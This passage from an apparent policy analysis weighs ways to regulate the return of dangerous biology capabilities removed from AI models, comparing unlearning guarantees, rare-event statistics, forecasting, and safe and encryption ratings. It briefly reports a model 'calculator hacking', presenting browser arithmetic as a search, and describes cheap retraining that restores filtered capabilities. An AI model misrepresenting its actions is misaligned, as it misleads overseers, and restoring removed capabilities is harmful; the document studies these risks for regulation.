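Obtaining the guarantee can also make a model much less accurate. The usual method adds random noise to all of the model's weights while training continues on the remaining data. In one of Dolgova and Stich's tests, this cut an image classifier's accuracy from 88 per cent to below 20, where guessing would score 10, and 300 steps of further training did not restore it. They avoid most of the loss by adding noise to one block of weights at a time. But they tested this only on small image models, and their version of the guarantee holds only if the original and retrained models start out within a certain distance of each other. They have to estimate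 that distance. Language models are far larger, and nobody retrains one from scratch to measure it.

A proof about a method may not apply to the file a developer releases, because computers round numbers, and after many deletions the rounding errors can push the stored model away from the one in the proof. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, propose checking the finished file before release. Their check returns either "certified" or "inconclusive", and the developer has to repair or withhold an inconclusive model. The check works for simple final layers on top of a frozen language model, where the ideal result of retraining has an exact mathematical definition, which it lacks for a whole language model.

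### Estimating rare events from small samples

Statisticians have ways to estimate the probability of rare events without waiting for them to happen, and researchers have started to apply these methods to language models. One method is importance sampling, in which the tester makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each harmful answer. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the real model is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000.

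This worked well where they could check it. Their estimates mostly matched those from direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also used 30 per cent of their reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were reliable. But they had split the questions at random, so both groups contained the same kinds of question. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports errors of only about 1 per cent with a related method, for failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The lower of those rates is still 100 times one in a million.

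Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into steps. If one attempt in ten completes the first of six steps toward a dangerous answer, and one in ten of the remaining attempts completes each later step, the overall probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A tester can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample because one in ten is not rare. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested this idea on events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They used tiny models, with one to four layers, and the event was a model choosing a particular next word.

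Some of the methods Parulekar and Liu compared often never found the event and estimated its probability as zero, while another tended to overestimate it. When they counted errors in both directions equally, splitting beat the best rival on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that overestimated could score best. A regulator worried about weapons should usually prefer the second way of scoring and distrust any method that can return zero.

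### Forecasts checked against what happened

Testers can also estimate risk beyond the tested sample by extending a trend. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten queries in a small sample that were most likely to draw out a harmful answer. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes in their main test, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low. They assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the earlier ones and that attackers would not adapt.

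Accuracy to within a factor of ten is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it is a wide margin for a legal limit. A forecast of 1 in 1,000,000 could count as a success even if the true probability were 1 in 100,000.

In the most realistic check, OpenAI researchers compared forecasts with what models did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For banned content, they were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for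 the company's older tests.

The sizes of the forecasts were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. The researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

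OpenAI also says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. So even a company with about 1.3 million real conversations to analyse could not directly confirm a limit of one in a million. All of these studies forecast how models answer prompts, not how often retraining brings back a removed capability, which is the more important question for open-weight models.

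### Expert estimates and safety margins

Where there is no sample to extend, a regulator can ask experts, but it is hard to know which ones to believe. Suppose one expert puts the chance of recovery at one in a million and another at 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 cases without a recovery, both estimates are consistent with the record, since even a 1 in 10,000 chance would produce no recoveries about 90 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 clean cases to reject the second estimate. Experts can be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing, as the industry witness in the benzene case was.

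A regulator would do better to ask them questions whose answers could later be checked, such as whether anyone will publish an attack within a year that cuts the cost of restoring the capability to a particular model by 90 per cent. Recording how often they were right would produce a track record, and their answers would help to estimate a, the chance of a better attack, which matters more than p in most realistic cases.

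A safety margin allows for error without requiring an exact estimate of the probability. If a rule says that recovering the capability must cost at least $10,000, a regulator can require the removal to withstand a $100,000 attack. But choosing the size of the margin also takes evidence, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because it lacked that evidence.

Past errors are the best guide. None of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was wrong by more than a factor of 21. If those forecasts were independent and typical of future ones, up to 14 per cent of future forecasts could still be off by more than that, by the same reasoning as in the rule of three. The record is worse for resistance to tampering, where outside tests have cut developers' claims by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. A tenfold margin would have covered only the smaller of those errors.

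Open weights need a further margin because attacks get cheaper over time. If computing prices fall at the rate assumed earlier, an attack will cost 1/32 as much in ten years. For a $10,000 limit to hold that long, with a tenfold allowance for better attacks, the removal would have to withstand an attack costing $3.2 million today. The data filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would fall short of that by a factor of about 64,000.

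## Seven ways to write the rule, tried on one model

A regulator could write a limit on the return of a removed capability in at least seven ways. In the versions below, "the capability" means a score of at least 50 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, and all the limits are invented for illustration.

1. No detection: on the WMDP biology questions, the model shall score no better than guessing.
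2. Maximum probability: the chance that anyone restores the capability within ten years of release shall be no more than one in a million.
3. Two limits: a developer may not release a model with a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 of enabling an attack that kills more than 50 people, and need do nothing more if the chance is below 1 in 100,000. In between, the regulator weighs the cost of further safeguards, as the EPA does within its range.
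4. Recovery cost: restoring the capability shall cost an attacker at least $1 million.
5. Reference model: after equal retraining, the model shall do no better on the biology questions than a comparable model that never learned the capability.
6. Expected harm: releasing the model shall add no more than one expected death a year.
7. Gross disproportion: the developer shall keep reducing the risk until the next safeguard would cost grossly more than it gains.

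### One model, released in two ways

The test case is a model of about 7 billion parameters whose developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data and published the weights. The model scores 26 per cent on the biology questions, where guessing would score 25. Anyone with suitable documents can restore the capability with $100 of computing. That figure is rounded up from the estimated $50 needed to undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

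Suppose 20 people a year restore the capability to attack somebody. Each then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding where they would otherwise have failed, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. These figures are invented too, and nobody has good ones. The chance per person could as easily be 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000, and the death toll could be 1,000 or a million.

In the second version, the company keeps the same model on its own servers, where users can send prompts but cannot retrain it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the weights leak before the company deletes them, and that a leak would give the same 20 people a year access to them.

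The table gives the verdicts. "Cannot be judged" means that different plausible values of the missing fact lead to different verdicts.

| Rule | Open weights | Company's servers | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | Passes | Passes | Whether the named test includes retraining |
| Maximum probability | Fails | Fails, unless a leak is less likely than one in a million | Whether anyone capable will get the weights and try |
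| Two limits | Cannot be judged | Passes | How often a restored capability leads to an attack |
| Recovery cost | Fails | Cannot be judged | What it costs to steal the weights |
| Reference model | Passes, if the filter missed little | Same | How much the filter missed |
| Expected harm | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged | How often attacks succeed and how many people they kill |
| Gross disproportion | Cannot be judged | Passes, once the company has adopted the cheap safeguards | What the next safeguard costs and achieves |

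### Rules that look only at the model

With all 1,273 public biology questions, a score has to reach about 27 per cent before a tester can be reasonably sure it is not luck. Both versions of the model therefore pass the no-detection rule. On a test of 100 questions, a model could score 32 per cent and still pass, so a developer could pass more easily by using a shorter test. A model that knows no biology could also fail by always choosing the longest answer, which scores 46 per cent.

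If the regulator instead named a test that includes $100 of retraining, both versions would fail. That is the right result for the open weights, but it makes less sense for the model on the company's servers, because its users can't retrain it. A test for a hosted model should include pasting a relevant scientific paper into the prompt, because users can do that, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when they had a relevant abstract to read.

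The filtered model passes the reference-model rule because it is already close to a reference model, since its training left out most of the dangerous text. If a tester spends $100 on retraining it and $100 on retraining a true reference model, both will reach about 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the developer removed the capability thoroughly, but the capability is still cheap to restore. The rule is more useful for unlearning, where a treated model may regain the material much faster than a model trained on it for the first time.

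The verdict depends on how much dangerous text the filter missed, which varies a lot. Casper and colleagues cite one filtering attempt, for gpt-oss, that was ineffective. To find out how much the filter missed, the developer would have to train a second model with a stricter filter. O'Brien and colleagues' original training used about 1,800 times as many tokens as their retraining, so at the same price per token a second model would cost about $90,000, which is affordable for a model of this size.

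### Safes rated in minutes

The recovery-cost rule has precedents in two industries that also have to resist determined attackers. Safe makers sell products rated in minutes. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) includes the classes TL-15 and TL-30. "TL" stands for tool, and the retailer Safe & Vault Store explains that the number is how many minutes the safe must resist an attack with tools, counting only the time testers spend working on the safe. Both ratings cover attacks on the door and front face. For the TL-15X6 and TL-30X6 ratings, testers attack the body of the safe as well.

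Vault doors approved for the US government have a separate rating for each kind of entry. According to the DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors*, they resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry, which is meant to leave no trace, for 20 man-hours. A rule for AI models could likewise set one minimum for resistance to retraining on dangerous documents and another for permitted ones.

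The European Security Systems Association's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020) compares more than 50 burglary standards and finds several problems with rating by time alone. It reports that laboratories usually open a safe several times faster than burglars do, because they practise regularly, study the drawings and get more than one try. The same test time can also correspond to different levels of security. An American standard for cash machines has two levels, both with a 15-minute test, but the higher level is at least four times as secure because the testers use a different list of tools.

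The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, handles this by giving each tool a value for the effort of carrying and using it, and a factor for the risk the burglar runs. Testers combine these with the working time to get a single score. A similar score for a removed capability would count data and skill as well as computing. ESSA considers this the most realistic kind of standard, but warns that the values are subjective, that revisions take a long time to agree, and that someone has to recheck the standard every few years.

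Safe ratings also assume an alarm. A buyer chooses a rating based on how long a response takes, so a 30-minute safe is good enough if the guards arrive in 20. Nobody will interrupt someone who has downloaded a model's weights, so they can work on them for a year and practise on as many copies as they like. A company that hosts its model has a kind of alarm, because it can notice suspicious use and close the account.

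### Encryption rated in operations

Cryptographers rate encryption by the computation needed to break it. The US standards agency NIST defines S bits of security strength as requiring roughly 2ˢ basic operations to break. Each extra bit doubles the work, so moving from 112 bits to 128 multiplies it by 65,536.

Restoring the largest filtered model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or about 2⁶⁴ arithmetic operations. Breaking 112-bit encryption takes about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) times as many operations, and each is usually more work than a single arithmetic operation. No method of capability removal takes nearly that much computation to reverse.

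The 7-billion-parameter model with open weights fails the recovery-cost rule by a factor of 10,000. Its developer might reply that collecting the right documents would cost far more than the computing, so the rule has to state which costs count. To attack the model on the company's servers, someone must first get the weights. That model passes if stealing them would cost $5 million and fails if a $50,000 bribe would be enough.

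### Why a minimum cost has to expire

Suppose that better methods and cheaper computing halve the cost of recovery every year. Then

cost after t years = cost today / 2ᵗ

and a recovery that costs $1 million today will cost about $31,000 in five years. To keep the cost above $1 million for the whole five years, the removal would have to withstand a $32 million attack on the day of release.

Encryption standards account for this by setting dates. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) reproduces NIST's schedule, which accepts 112 bits for protecting data until the end of 2030 and disallows it from 2031. The schedule already forbids anything weaker for new protection. NIST also tells agencies to plan for someone breaking an algorithm outright, which can happen at any time. A spy can copy an encrypted file today and wait until breaking it becomes practical, and an attacker can do the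 same with published weights. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to meet, at release, the minimum for the last year of protection.

Cryptographers can prepare for 16 more years of yearly halving by adding 16 bits, which costs them little. AI developers have no such dial.

Standards for safes have changed too. The required resistance to surreptitious entry rose fortyfold, from 30 man-minutes to 20 man-hours, for US government security containers made after March 1991, according to KL Security's *ISOO Notice 2021-01 GSA Black Label Phase Out*. Replacing old equipment takes much longer than changing the standard. The DoD Lock Program's *What's New and Important* reports that an August 2026 notice extended the deadline for phasing out "black label" vault doors to October 2035.

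For a hosted model, a regulator could let the rating lapse after a year unless the company passes a new test, and sooner if someone publishes a better attack. If recovery costs halve every year, a company that wanted a two-year rating would have to show a recovery cost of $4 million at the start. For open weights, a lapsed rating can at most stop official downloads. Retesting the weights is still worthwhile, because it shows how fast recovery costs fall and therefore how large a margin the next model needs.

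### Rules that need a probability

The open-weight model fails the maximum-probability rule almost regardless of the facts. Anyone with the documents, some skill and $100 is nearly certain to succeed, so the model could pass only if nobody tried. To keep the chance of an attempt in ten years below one in a million, attempts would have to happen no more than about once every 10 million years. A safety researcher who retrained the model to test it would also break the rule as written. The rule should instead limit the probability that someone restores the capability and then misuses it or passes it on.

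The hosted model does no better on the invented figures, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak is already a thousand times too high. A company could in principle make a leak less likely than one in a million, but it could not prove it had done so.

The two-limits rule applies to the chance of an attack rather than the chance that the capability resurfaces, so it needs more guesses. Plausible guesses can put the yearly chance of an attack above, between or below the limits. With open weights, if 20 people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a year, the total is 2 in 10,000, which is between the limits. If each person's chance is 1 in 10,000, the total is above the upper limit, and if it is 1 in 10 million, the total is below the lower one.

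For the hosted model, the same range of estimates is enough to apply the rule. Even at 1 in 10,000 per person, the yearly chance of an attack is at most 2 in a million, which is below the lower limit and would stay below it if a leak were nearly five times as likely. A regulator can therefore apply this rule without knowing the missing fact when every plausible value falls on the same side of a limit.

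The expected-harm rule also depends on how many people an attack would kill, which is unknown. The central figures give two expected deaths a year for open weights, above the limit of one, and the extreme figures give anything from 0.002 to 2,000. For the hosted model, the range is 0.000002 to 2, so it would fail only near the most pessimistic end. If an equally capable unfiltered model is already free to download, the added harm is close to zero and even the open-weight version passes. Anterola and colleagues set no numerical minimum for biology because evidence for such figures is lacking.

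Engineers have had similar trouble with industrial accidents. *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (Miller, 2018) describes databases of leaks from oil and gas equipment that contain two, one or no examples of the large leaks that cause disasters. Estimates of how often large leaks occur can then be uncertain by several orders of magnitude, yet some analysts quote them to four significant figures. They fill the gap with data on small leaks, which have different causes. A small leak may come from a worn seal, while a major release is more likely to follow a design or maintenance error. Miller, a safety consultant, stopped using calculated risks after ten years and now relies on reasoned arguments. He reports that this was "universally successful", though that is his own assessment. His criticism of the data applies even more strongly to AI models, which have no comparable record of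 misuse.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks so far as is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case, Lord Justice Asquith explained what this means. The owner of a mine puts the risk on one scale and the money, time and trouble of averting it on the other. The owner may leave the risk alone only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the safety regulator's views, turns this into a formula. A safeguard is not worth adding if

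cost / benefit > disproportion factor

The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has no fixed method for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE also says that a cost-benefit calculation cannot be the only argument, and that a company may not use one to undermine established good practice.

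One possible safeguard for the open-weight model is to host it instead of publishing the weights. On the central figures, this would save about 20 lives over ten years. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $200 million. If the research and products people would have built on the open weights are worth $500 million, the ratio of lost value to benefit is 2.5. The developer may then publish under a factor of 2 but not under a factor of 10. The ratio could be as low as 0.0025 or as high as 2,500, and if the true risk is near either end of its range, choosing 2 or 10 doesn't change the decision.

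HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions in this way, especially when they want to show that a safeguard is not worth its cost. Published weights also have no retirement date, so the calculation should cover more than ten years. HSE discounts future health benefits by an effective 1.5 per cent a year, which makes a death avoided in 30 years worth 64 per cent of one avoided now.

When nobody can tell which answer is right, the side with the burden of proof loses. In *Edwards*, that side was the mine owner. A developer in the same position could not publish the model until it had shown that the drawbacks of keeping it on its own servers grossly outweighed the benefits.

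On the central figures, the hosted model's remaining risk is valued at only $200,000 over ten years. Even if that is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company could refuse any safeguard that costs more than $2 million. But it could not use this calculation to justify dropping its conversation filters if those are established good practice.

Miller shows that the errors in two risk estimates may not cancel out when an analyst compares the options. If one option leaves a risk of 5, give or take 1, and another leaves 4, give or take 1, the second option's risk could be anywhere from 3 lower to 1 higher than the first's.

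Britain is now reconsidering the gross disproportion test. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) recounts that in 2011 the country's highest court called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. A government taskforce on nuclear regulation has proposed that safeguards should simply be proportionate to the risk. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) notes that no law defines "grossly disproportionate" and promises a definition for the nuclear industry. It also says the industry has become too cautious. Regulators' guidance sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

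The United States may abandon a similar duty. Its nuclear regulator has proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping its fixed dose limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*). A health physicist quoted in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) calls the idea behind the requirement fair, but says that in practice it forced companies to take ever stricter measures and left unclear what counts as reasonable. A fixed limit is clearer, but a company that meets it has no duty to take even a cheap further step.

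### How the rules compare

| Rule | Ease of checking | How a developer could game it | Response to the size of the harm | Burden on useful research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | Easy | Choose a short or weak test | None | High, if neighbouring knowledge has to go too |
| Maximum probability | Impossible at one in a million | Underestimate the number of attackers | None | Very high, since it would stop most open releases |
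| Two limits | Hard, except in clear cases | Aim estimates just below a limit | Only through the kind of attack it names | Moderate, since the regulator can consider it |
| Recovery cost | Fairly easy | Leave out the cheapest attack | None, unless the minimum varies with the danger | High for open weights until removal improves |
| Reference model | Moderate, but needs a second model | Choose a poor reference model | None | Low |
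| Expected harm | Very hard | Adjust any of several guesses | Full | Varies, because the rule ignores benefits |
| Gross disproportion | Hard, and different for each case | Exaggerate the cost of safeguards | Full | Counted directly as a cost |

The rules that are easiest to check don't depend on how much harm the capability could do. A $1 million minimum applies equally to a model that knows textbook biology and one that could design a new virus, as long as both can reach 50 per cent on the test. The expected-harm and gross-disproportion rules distinguish the two, but only by using numbers that an inspector cannot verify.

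The burden on research comes partly from what developers remove. Casper and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' filter discarded many harmless documents, and that some dangerous skills, such as hacking, are hard to separate from useful ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a method that might reduce this burden. During training, the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can then give the public a version without that part and give trusted researchers the complete model.

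The rest of the burden comes from keeping weights private. Casper and colleagues credit the open release of DeepSeek R1 with letting outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available. If a recovery-cost rule set a minimum that no method can meet, it would prevent this kind of work, even on models too weak to be dangerous. The rule could avoid this by exempting models that would be harmless even with the capability restored.

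### After a breach

If a model fails before release, the developer can filter the data again, host the model instead of publishing it, or cancel it. Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer gives people limited access and watches for unexpected uses while a breach is still reversible, then publishes the weights.

A company that discovers a breach in a hosted model can withdraw the model, repair it and check its records for people who exploited the breach. Anterola and colleagues cite a review of twelve company policies, nine of which already set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

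Nobody can recall published weights. The developer and hosting websites can stop offering the files, but Casper and colleagues say that this only makes a model much less accessible and does not affect existing copies. Withdrawing a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b one week later would allow about 700,000 more downloads. Withdrawal also affects law-abiding users most, since an attacker who already has a copy loses nothing.

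The developer, researchers and regulator can then only limit the damage. The developer can tell the authorities which capability is easier to restore than it thought and how much skill that takes, without publishing the method. Researchers can look for modified copies, though the tools for tracing them are still immature. The regulator can fine the developer or require a larger margin for its next model. None of this makes the published model safer, so a rule for open weights has to prevent nearly all of the harm before release.

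### Who sets the number and who revises it

This kind of rule involves a judgment about how much risk people should bear, a calculation that turns the judgment into a test, and the test itself. A government, or a regulator that answers to one, should make the judgment, because most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers. Specialists in AI security and biology are better placed to do the calculation, and testers should reach their verdict independently of the developer. Anterola and colleagues argue for a minimum standard that applies to all companies, with a shared way of measuring it, so that outsiders can compare companies and no company gains by weakening its own threshold. Any company could still choose a stricter standard.

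Britain is dividing the work on nuclear risk in a similar way. The government will define gross disproportion in legislation, an independent panel will clarify what counts as a tolerable risk, and the regulators will rewrite their guidance to match. The panel was due to report by June 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September. A new attack can suddenly make a removed capability easier to recover, so a limit that only new legislation can change would often be out of date.

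A legislature could instead write the principle into law and let a regulator choose the number, which would expire on a set date. The law could also specify what happens if the regulator is late in replacing it. For example, the minimum recovery cost could double every year until the regulator sets a new one, so that a delay makes the rule stricter.

Revision also gives industry a chance to loosen the rule. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, lobbied the British taskforce to replace gross disproportion, and he says the taskforce's test is "substantively identical" to the one the firm proposed. The firm may be right about the law, but a regulator that revises a limit every year will receive such proposals each time, mostly from companies that would save money. The regulator should publish the evidence for each change, including what testers spent on the cheapest successful attack.
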